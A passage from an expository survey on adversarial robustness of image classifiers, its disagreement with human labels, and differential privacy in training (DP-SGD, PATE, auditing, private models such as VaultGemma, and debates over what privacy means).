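All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two.

Some of the success rates may be slightly too high. For the L0 attack, the paper reports 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without consensus, a total of 107 for only 100 images. The 2019 paper, which describes an earlier stage of the same study, gives 48 changed labels, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for the L-infinity attack at 0.3. The higher numbers may count images on which a new label merely had the most votes, the looser rule that both papers used to select images for testing models. Even by the lower numbers, the radii are too large for many digits. The success of the handmade images at 0.4 suggests that the automated attack greatly underestimates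 how many digits are vulnerable.

### Robust models agree with people less

The next table compares six models. The first two columns of figures give the usual robust accuracy, measured against the original labels. The last three show how often the model agreed with the new human label on successful invariance-based examples. The "PGD" models had adversarial training. ABS (analysis by synthesis), its variant Binary-ABS and L0 Sparse are other defences.

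| Model | Robust accuracy, L0 (25 pixels) | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement, L0 | Agreement, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement, L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L-infinity PGD, r = 0.3 | 0% | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| L2 PGD, r = 2 | 40% | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 43% | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
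| L0 Sparse | 45% | 8% | 38% | 19% | 27% |

The undefended network has no robustness by the usual measure, but it agrees with people more often than any of the robust models on all three sets. The two models that best resist L-infinity attacks at radius 0.3 agree with people on none of the successful examples at that radius. Among the robust models, greater robustness does not always come with less agreement. Binary-ABS, for instance, resists L0 attacks better than L2 PGD does and also agrees with people more often on the L0 examples.

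These comparisons rest on few images. Only 21 examples at r = 0.3 changed the human label, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The choice of undefended network also matters. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the L0 examples, compared with 58% for ABS and 56% for L-infinity PGD. It agreed with them on none of the L-infinity examples. The undefended network in the 2020 paper was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and it scored much higher.

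Better evidence comes from networks that shared one design and differed only in the radius of their adversarial training, from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the networks' labels matched people's less often. Even radii below 0.1 reduced agreement, which the argument about balls does not predict, since such small changes are unlikely to turn one digit into another. Robustness did not extend beyond the training radius: a network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under perturbation-based attacks of 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. The insensitivity did extend further, and a network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance-based examples at 0.3 and 0.4.

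In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) observed the same decline on the handmade images. Their network's labels matched people's on 80.0% of these images after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training. They then trained a network on both kinds of adversarial example, using new labels from ten people for 500 automatically generated examples. This network reached 79.0% accuracy on perturbation-based examples and 71.0% agreement with people on the handmade ones. Human labels were necessary because the attack algorithm often changed an image's label when the correct label had stayed the same. When the researchers retrained the ordinary network with the algorithm's labels instead, its accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9%.

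### A correct proof with the wrong labels

Tramèr and colleagues examined a model whose developers had proved mathematically that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under any L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. The model gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated examples at this radius, but its labels matched the human evaluators' labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade examples.

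The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, which people no longer thought was right. We can learn little about this particular model from its low scores, because any model that fully satisfied the definition at r = 0.4 would score about the same. People changed their answer on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changed its answer within that radius would agree with them on about 63% and 12%.

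### Overly robust features

The certified model ignores changes that matter but still classifies ordinary test images accurately, so MNIST must contain features that predict the label and change little under large perturbations, but differ from what people use to identify a digit. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. Their example is the number of bright pixels, which is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general. Within MNIST, however, it is a fairly good predictor, and L-infinity changes of 0.4 do not affect it much.

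They explain how such features arise with an artificial task. Each input belongs to a class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has these features:

- x₁ equals z/2. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- Each of d further features varies randomly around z/√d, with variance k.

In the world at large, k is big. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. But people who assemble a dataset tend to remove unusual inputs, just as the creators of MNIST centred and straightened the digits. In the model, this cleaning lowers k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class in 95.5% of the dataset.

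A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is therefore right 95.5% of the time on these data. Since x₂ is either 1 or −1, an L-infinity attacker with r = 0.99 cannot reverse its sign, so the robust accuracy is 95.5% as well. But x₁ is only 0.5 or −0.5, and the same attacker can reverse the oracle's label for every input. If we compare the classifier's answers with the oracle's labels for the altered inputs, the attacker can make it wrong every time. More test data of the same kind would not expose the problem, because they would have gone through the same cleaning. (The paper also adds a few labelling errors, which barely change these figures.)

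Tramèr and colleagues also claim that the most accurate classifier for these data is vulnerable to tiny changes in the d weak features. This does not follow from the task as they define it, because x₁ alone determines the oracle's label and the other features contain no information about the labelling errors. The argument about x₂ does not depend on this claim.

One possible remedy is data augmentation, in which developers randomly vary features during training that they know should not matter. In the artificial task, randomising everything except x₁ would force the classifier to rely on x₁. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits slightly before adding the adversarial perturbation. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, and high robust accuracy at large radii became harder to achieve, as expected if some of the labels at those radii are wrong. Even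 with augmentation, however, networks trained with large radii agreed with people less often than an undefended network.

### Would a smaller radius be enough?

One objection is that changes of 0.3 and 0.4 are far larger than the standard L-infinity radius for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that the norm and human judgement can also disagree on photographs at radii above 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues used changes of 32/255 to turn CIFAR-10 images of one class gradually into another, and Sharif, Bauer and Reiter reported in 2018 that 25/255 is enough to reliably mislead human labellers. On ImageNet, Co and colleagues made a cat look like a shower curtain with a change of 16/255. Because all these changes are larger than 8/255, they don't show that the standard radius is too large.

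Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the standard radius against human judgement. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and collected the 2,629 test images on which it failed. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, rating their confidence in each answer. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals.

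The researchers called an image valid if two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the network's label over the original, so the image had apparently changed to show something else. The rest were too ambiguous to identify. Of the full test set of 10,000 images, about 7% were invalid and about 3% had clearly changed label.

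On such images the benchmark errs in the opposite direction from the MNIST results. It counted the change in the network's answer as a failure, even though most people's answer changed in the same way. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly. This is close to the ceiling of about 90% that they predicted for networks by extrapolating from models of different sizes. If they are right, the goal for this benchmark should be around 90% rather than 100%. But the estimate assumes people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might reduce their accuracy further. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three human raters,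 all from the research team. Still, the study is good evidence that a perturbation limit of 8/255 is too large for some images, though it is too large for far fewer images than a limit of 0.4 is on MNIST.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite several other studies, using larger images, that found adversarial perturbations affect people, including 2023 work by Veerabadran and colleagues. In their summary, Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that examples made with ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that perturbations with a small L2 norm, which researchers often describe as barely noticeable, can change how people classify ImageNet photographs. The effect was stronger when the network used to make the perturbations had been trained for robustness, and extra viewing time did not always help.

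These findings complicate the idea of a labelling oracle. If people's labels depend on how long they look, or if people disagree, an image may have no single correct label. In the MNIST study, 18 of the 100 L0 images had no label that 70% of people agreed on.

### Distances based on perception

Another response is to replace the Lp norm with a distance closer to human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). To compare two images, LPIPS runs both through a neural network, rescales the internal values at each layer, and takes the L2 distance between the two lists of values. Comparing only the final outputs would not be enough, since Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) made images of quite different things that produced the same outputs.

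Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against human perception. Participants recruited online saw an original and an altered image for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the two images were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers. The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated strongly with the share of people who noticed a difference (correlation coefficient 0.94). L2 distance correlated less strongly than LPIPS, even when LPIPS was computed from an untrained network.

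This correlation compares averages over attacks, so it does not guarantee that LPIPS is accurate for each image. It also concerns only whether people notice a change, and a noticeable change, such as a sticker in the corner of a photograph, usually leaves the label as it was if it does not affect the main subject. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore distinguish a perceptual attacker, who may make only changes that people cannot see, from an unrestricted one, who may produce any image that people and the classifier label differently. An invisible change cannot alter the label people give, so a limit below the threshold of visibility avoids invariance-based examples, but it offers no protection against visible changes such as the sticker.

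They then used LPIPS in place of the Lp norm in adversarial training. The table shows accuracies on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The spatial attack warps the image slightly and the colour attack shifts its colours. "All five" is the share of images that a model classified correctly under all five attacks: these two, the L-infinity and L2 attacks, and one based on JPEG compression.

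| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Colour | All five | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The LPIPS-trained network resisted all five attacks far better than the other networks, although its training included none of them. But it was less accurate on unaltered images, and less robust to L-infinity and L2 attacks than the networks trained specifically for them. The strongest attack within the LPIPS limit reduced its accuracy to 2.4% (last column). A distance that follows perception more closely gives developers a better target, but this network was still far from meeting it.

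Researchers still use learned distances as a substitute for human judgement. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) examined L1 attacks on ImageNet. These attacks tend to concentrate their changes in a few pixels. Capping the change to each value at 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate only from 89.43% to 85.51% and brought the altered images closer to the originals, as measured by learned perceptual distances. The paper notes that this does not directly show that people would find the changes harder to detect.

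Networks and people also classify images differently when those images are far from any original image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. The researchers started from random noise and used gradients to alter it until the network confidently classified it as, for example, a cat. Many of the resulting images still look like noise to people. The researchers then estimated the dimension of each set, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was between 10 and 20.

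They argue that this explains adversarial examples, because a set that extends in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any given image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as the explanation predicts, but even the most robust were far from the figure for photographs. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between networks and people, because it compares every image that a network accepts with natural photographs only, and people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or through visible noise.

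## Privacy defined by differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a training procedure's results may differ between neighbouring datasets. Two datasets are neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they otherwise agree. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

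Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here the output is the trained model. S might be all the retinal classifiers that are more than 99% confident about one patient's scan. Suppose 10% of training runs without this patient's record produce a classifier in S. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, at most 11.1% of runs with his record will. With ε = 1 the limit is 27.2%. Since D and D′ can be swapped, there is also a lower limit, which is 3.7% with ε = 1.

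### The parts of the definition

Developers decide what counts as a record. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) defines it as one image and its label. The guarantee applies to a single record and weakens for a group of records, such as several scans of the same patient.

A useful procedure must be random, because a deterministic one can satisfy the definition only if it produces the same model from every dataset. Suppose a deterministic procedure produces different models from two neighbouring datasets. If S contains only the model produced from D, the two probabilities are 1 and 0, which violates the inequality for any δ below 1.

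The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours and every S. Unlike robust error, differential privacy does not average over individuals, so the patient with the most unusual scan has the same guarantee as everyone else. The guarantee also holds whatever the attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues consider an attacker who can read the model's parameters and even control all the other training records.

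The term δ allows for rare outcomes that break the limit set by e^ε, and it has to be very small. For example, a procedure that publishes one of n records at random always exposes somebody, but it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because adding or removing a record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n. Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ below 1/n.

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* that differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, not of the dataset. It is also not a property of the finished model. Suppose a classifier answers "healthy" to every photograph. If a procedure produces this classifier whatever the data, the classifier reveals nothing about the data, but if a procedure produces it only when a certain patient is in the dataset, it reveals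 that he is there. Because the classifier is the same in both cases, nobody can tell them apart by inspecting it.

The privacy guarantee also depends on how the random numbers are chosen. A computer generates them from a starting number, the seed, and researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat an experiment. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, warn that fixing the seed breaks the guarantee, as does choosing it by any rule an attacker could replicate, because the attacker then knows more about the noise. Once a differentially private procedure has produced a model, however, no further computation on the model alone can weaken the guarantee.

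### What ε means for an attacker

In membership inference, the attacker has to decide whether a model came from D or D′. Her true positive rate is the share of members that she identifies as members, and her false positive rate is the share of non-members that she wrongly calls members. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every possible attack obeys two limits:

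- true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ
- true negative rate ≤ e^ε × false negative rate + δ

With a negligible δ, these limits give the following ceilings:

| ε | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Highest accuracy when half the records are members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

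At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Multiplying the 1% false positive rate by e^8, about 2,981, gives a limit far above 100%, so only the limit on true negatives keeps the maximum share of members identified just below 100%.

Real attacks usually fall well short of these ceilings, although a weak attack does not prove that a model is private. The ceiling applies to the pair of datasets for which one record makes the greatest difference, and most records have less influence because they resemble others. The proofs for common training methods also assume that the attacker sees the model after every update, whereas a real attacker may see only the final model or its outputs. In addition, ε is only an upper limit on what leaks, and a better proof can sometimes lower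 it without any change to the procedure.

### Noise and sensitivity

The usual way to satisfy the definition is to compute a function g of the dataset and add random noise in proportion to its sensitivity. The sensitivity is the largest value of ‖g(D) − g(D′)‖ over all pairs of neighbouring datasets D and D′. The choice of norm depends on the kind of noise.

Laplace noise has a probability density proportional to exp(−|z|/b), where b is its scale. If one record shifts g by a vector v, the density of any output changes by a factor of at most exp(‖v‖₁/b), because each entry vᵢ changes the exponent by at most |vᵢ|/b and these bounds add up to ‖v‖₁/b. If b equals the L1 sensitivity divided by ε, the factor never exceeds e^ε, and δ can be 0.

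The density of Gaussian noise depends on squared L2 length, so the effect of a shift depends on its L2 length. The ratio of the two densities grows without limit for outputs far from the centre, so a positive δ has to cover these rare outputs. Abadi and colleagues cite a result that, for ε below 1, noise with a standard deviation of σ times the L2 sensitivity gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if δ is at least 0.8 × exp(−(σε)²/2).

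Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. One patient changes this count by at most 1, so the L1 and L2 sensitivities are both 1. At ε = 0.5, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, while Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001 needs about 9.5. If the hospital instead publishes 10,000 counts and one patient could affect them all, the L1 sensitivity is 10,000, but the L2 sensitivity is only √10,000 = 100. The noise on each count then needs a standard deviation of about 28,000 if it is Laplace, or about 950 if it is Gaussian. Gaussian noise therefore suits a neural network's gradient better, since the gradient may have millions of entries.

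### DP-SGD

Developers could in principle train a network normally and add noise to its final parameters. But nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can change those parameters, and Abadi and colleagues argue that noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), adds noise at every update instead. The gradient from a single record can also be arbitrarily long, so the method first shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed L2 length C, the clip norm. Each update runs as follows:

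1. Choose a random batch by including each of the N training records independently with probability q, so that the expected batch size is L = qN.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch separately.
3. Divide each gradient by its L2 length over C if it is longer than C, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
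6. Divide by L and move the parameters against the result.

With C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged. The network itself does not limit the length of a record's gradient, but clipping limits it to C. Adding or removing a record can therefore change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, so the sum has an L2 sensitivity of C.

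If a model with a million parameters is trained with a clip norm of 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and batches of 1,000 records, each update adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the million entries in the summed gradient. The noise vector then has a length of about √1,000,000 = 1,000, or about 1 after dividing by the batch size. The averaged gradient has a length of at most 1, which it reaches only if every record's gradient is at least that long before clipping and they all point the same way. In practice the gradients partly cancel, so most of the update is noise.

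Training still works because the noise is spread over a million directions, so its standard deviation in any one of them, including the direction of the averaged gradient, is only 0.001. The noise also changes direction at each update. If the averaged gradient has length 0.1 and keeps its direction for 100 updates, the gradients add up to a length of 10. Over the same updates, the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, from about 1 to about 10. A batch ten times as large would cut the noise to a tenth. Bao and Bindschaedler found that large batches with a high noise multiplier worked best in a wide variety of experiments.

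If the clip norm C is too small, the average of the clipped gradients may point in a very different direction from the true gradient. If C is too large, the method adds more noise than necessary. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Computing and clipping a separate gradient for every record also slows training. According to Bao and Bindschaedler, one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training, although newer implementations have reduced the difference.

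### Adding up the privacy loss

Each update uses the training data again and leaks a little more information about it. If a procedure consists of k steps that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the whole procedure satisfies (kε, kδ)-differential privacy. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01, the total ε is 100, which is too large for the privacy guarantee to be useful.

A better bound follows from treating the privacy loss as a random quantity. The loss at an output o is the logarithm of Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o]. Some outputs make D look more likely and others D′, so over many steps the losses partly cancel. In return for an additional failure probability δ′, the total ε falls from kε to

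kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

For the same 10,000 steps and δ′ = 0.00001, the total ε is about 5.8. Kairouz and colleagues later worked out the exact worst case when only each step's ε and δ are known.

DP-SGD allows a still lower total, partly because each batch is a random sample. A record outside the batch cannot affect the update, and the attacker does not know which records are in it. If a step satisfies the definition with ε = 1 for its batch and each record enters the batch with probability 0.01, the step's ε for the whole dataset is ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017.

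Abadi and colleagues also used the exact shape of the Gaussian noise. For several values of λ, their method, the moments accountant, computes the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × privacy loss) at each step and adds these logarithms across steps to get a total, α(λ). The procedure then satisfies the definition for any ε, with δ equal to the smallest value of exp(α(λ) − λε) across those values of λ. For the same training and noise, with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26 and the older theorem gives ε = 9.34.

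The proof assumes that each record enters each batch independently. Many programs instead shuffle the data and split it into equal batches, as Abadi and colleagues did for speed, so the calculated ε does not strictly apply to those programs.

### PATE

Papernot and colleagues developed another method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which works with any learning method. Developers divide the private data into separate parts and train one model, a "teacher", on each. Each teacher then predicts a label for a new image, which counts as one vote. The developers add Laplace noise to the number of votes for each label and choose the label with the highest noisy count. Each record is used to train only one teacher, so changing a record can change at most one vote. That lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the L1 sensitivity is 2. With a noise scale of 20, each answer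 satisfies the definition with ε = 2/20 = 0.1.

The teachers are not private, and every label they produce adds to the privacy loss. The developers therefore use them to label a limited number of public images, train a "student" model on these images, and release only the student. Users can query the student any number of times without further privacy loss. The method requires suitable public data.

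Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs:

| Dataset | Labels from the teachers | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

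The individual MNIST teachers averaged only 83.86% accuracy. The student did much better because it also learned from thousands of unlabeled public images.

The values of ε in the table depend on how strongly the teachers agreed. If 240 of 250 teachers choose the same label, changing one vote almost never changes the winner, so the answer reveals very little. An analysis that ignores agreement gives an ε of about 5.8 instead of 2.04 for MNIST and about 26 instead of 8.19 for SVHN. But the extent of agreement also reveals information about the private data, so the lower values need added noise before publication. Papernot and colleagues reported them without this noise and put its scale at less than 0.5 for MNIST and 1.0 for SVHN. In 2018 they improved the method by making the teachers more selective about which images they label.

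### Auditing

A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an attack can give a lower bound. The limit on true positives implies that ε is at least ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate). Suppose auditors train 1,000 models with a chosen record and 1,000 without it. Their attack classifies 200 models in the first group and 10 in the second as trained with the record. The ratio is 20, so the estimated lower bound is ln 20, or about 3, before allowing for sampling error. If the developers claimed ε = 1, which permits a ratio of at most 2.7, their proof or their program almost certainly contains a mistake.

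An audit can refute a claim in this way but cannot confirm one. It also takes a lot of computation, especially when ε is large. At ε = 8 the permitted ratio is 2,981, so even an attack that recognises every member could demonstrate the full value only if it produced at most one false positive in about 3,000 models.

Bao and Bindschaedler describe how researchers have strengthened audits and reduced the computation they need. Jagielski and colleagues used poisoned records designed to be easy to detect in the finished model. Nasr and colleagues found that DP-SGD may protect data better in realistic settings than its proof guarantees. They later reduced the number of training runs for an audit to two, and Steinke and colleagues reduced it to one. Hu and colleagues found that models with the same ε, and therefore the same upper limit on leakage, can leak quite different amounts depending on settings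 such as the batch size or learning rate.

### Private image classifiers

Accuracy under differential privacy depends mainly on whether developers start from a network already trained on other images. Bao and Bindschaedler trained models on CIFAR-10 with 500 different seeds for each setting. In one series they trained a standard image network from scratch, and in the other they adapted a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. The privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 data.

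| ε | From scratch, mean | From scratch, lowest to highest | Adapted network, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 77.56% | 76.03–79.64% | 98.32% |
| 8 | 66.56% | 64.13–68.61% | 98.01% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 57.90–63.47% | 98.00% |
| 1 | 42.45% | 40.20–45.69% | 97.83% |

For the adapted network, even ε = 1 costs only half a percentage point. From scratch, it costs 35 points.

More elaborate methods do better from scratch. At ε = 8, the best accuracy Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced was 79.83%, and the highest published claim they list is 82.5%, while ordinary training can exceed 95%. At ε = 1, they reproduced 60.88% with a method that trains on hand-designed features instead of raw pixels. Another method, which first trains the network on artificial images generated by random processes, which contain nobody's data, reached 72.48%. The gap is larger on ImageNet, where they list 39.2% at ε = 8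 from scratch and 81.7% at ε = 4 for a network previously trained on about 300 million images.

Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 methods whose developers had claimed record accuracy, to find out which of the reported improvements were real. Their results were consistent with the original papers for all 11, but only seven methods fully delivered the claimed improvement with other datasets or networks. For example, one paper recommended adapting only the first and last layers of an existing network, but on other datasets this was often no better than adapting the last layer alone. Another technique raised the accuracy of a standard network by about one percentage point but lowered the accuracy of an already improved network.

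Part of the problem is chance. In the table above, two runs at ε = 8 could differ by more than four points when only the seed changed. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated a dishonest researcher who presents the best three of ten runs as a new method and compares them with three random runs of the same method. By a common rule of thumb, the supposedly new method won in 357 of 1,000 trials at ε = 8 and 402 at ε = 0.5. The paired t-test they recommend reduced these false wins to 153 and 191. Ordinary training was only slightly less vulnerable, with 345 false wins by the rule of thumb and 141 by the t-test.

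In July 2026, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues reported much higher CIFAR-10 accuracy in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, reaching 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.61% at ε = 8 when training from scratch. Their method protects only the images and treats the labels as public, which is a weaker guarantee than DP-SGD's. For each training image, it replaces the network's confidences with a random draw that tends to resemble them, then computes the gradient from that draw.

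The proof appears to have a gap. Rao and colleagues argue that the gradient computation uses only the randomised confidences and so cannot weaken their privacy. But the gradient for a first-layer weight also depends on the pixel values that the weight multiplies, so the update uses the original image again, without noise. Unless the proof can account for this, it does not support the reported values of ε, and the accuracies are not comparable with those of DP-SGD.

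### Private language models

Language models learn from far more data, which makes very large batches possible. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google used DP-SGD to train a one-billion-parameter model from scratch. They called it the largest openly released language model trained entirely with differential privacy. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and repeated sequences count as separate records.

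The expected batch was 517,989 sequences, and the noise multiplier was 0.614. By the same arithmetic as in the example above, the averaged noise had a length of about 0.04 times the clip norm, even though this model has a thousand times as many parameters. The dataset of 13 trillion tokens contains nearly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch. This low chance is how the total ε could stay at 2 over 100,000 updates. The value of δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, which is about the upper limit that Abadi and colleagues recommend.

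The table compares scores on three standard tests with those of a newer Google model without privacy and those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

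Sinha and colleagues conclude that privately trained models now perform roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. That is fair overall, though GPT-2 scores almost nine points higher than VaultGemma on HellaSwag. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is not entirely due to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the design and training data of the previous generation, Gemma 2.

VaultGemma's developers also tested whether the model had memorised its training text. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens. They counted a continuation as memorised if it was identical or differed by no more than 10%. VaultGemma produced no such continuations, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. The test detects only exact or near copies, so it does not measure how well a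 membership inference attack would do. For such an attack, ε = 2 still allows a true positive rate of up to 7.4% at a 1% false positive rate.

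## What differential privacy leaves out of human ideas of privacy

Differential privacy compares the results of an analysis with and without one person's record. If an attacker could learn something about that person equally well from other people's records, the definition does not count this as a loss of privacy, even if what the attacker learns harms her.

### The smoking study

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of Mary, a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premiums. The study would have reached the same conclusion without her record, so her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part. Dwork concludes that the finding harms Mary but her participation does not. The finding also helps her by leading her to join a programme to stop smoking.

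Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from taking part. Suppose an insurer consults a study's results before deciding whether to cover Mary, and would refuse her with a probability of 20% if she had not taken part. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the probability of refusal is at most 22.1% if she does. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, accept that more is known about a smoker after such a study than before. They say this does not count as leaking his information under differential privacy, since the effect on him is the same whether or not he was in the data.

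A stricter definition would compare what an attacker knows about a person before and after publication. But *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that this would make publishing any general knowledge, including the link between smoking and cancer, a privacy violation. Dwork also notes that the analyst and the attacker are the same party, so results that taught the attacker nothing would teach the analyst nothing.

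In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang use the term "non-independent reasoning" for learning about one record from others that follow the same pattern. They argue that if this reasoning is accurate enough, it can disclose private information about an individual even when every published answer satisfies differential privacy.

The same disagreement arose in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to release its 2020 statistics with differentially private noise. Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested a standard method of predicting a person's race or ethnicity from surname and address, which combines the ethnic makeup of each census block with how common each surname is in each group. For about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, the predictions were as accurate with the noisy data as with the 2010 census data. Kenny and colleagues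 concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

Ten researchers, including Dwork and Roth, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) that the prediction is like estimating a smoker's risk of cancer. They argued that it describes a statistical pattern rather than a person's own census answer, because it can change if she moves across the country. In *Comment*, a reply to other critics, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) agreed that such predictions do not violate differential privacy, but maintained that the predictions still substantially increase the risk of disclosing information the Bureau wanted to protect.

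So the two sides agree about the mathematics. No method could prevent these predictions without hiding the link between ethnicity and place, which is part of what people use the census to study. The comparison with smoking would fail for a block with only one household, because the block's ethnic makeup would be that household's answer. But differentially private noise does hide this kind of information.

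Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, described it as a formal distinction between "your secrets and secrets about you", as quoted in Towards Data Science's *Common misconceptions about differential privacy*.

### The unit of privacy

The unit of privacy is whatever the procedure treats as one record, which may be a single training example, everything one user contributed, or a whole group's data.

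If δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. Suppose a user has 50 records in a dataset and the procedure guarantees ε = 1 for each. Removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7. Removing all 50 can change it by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the user's guarantee is only ε = 50.

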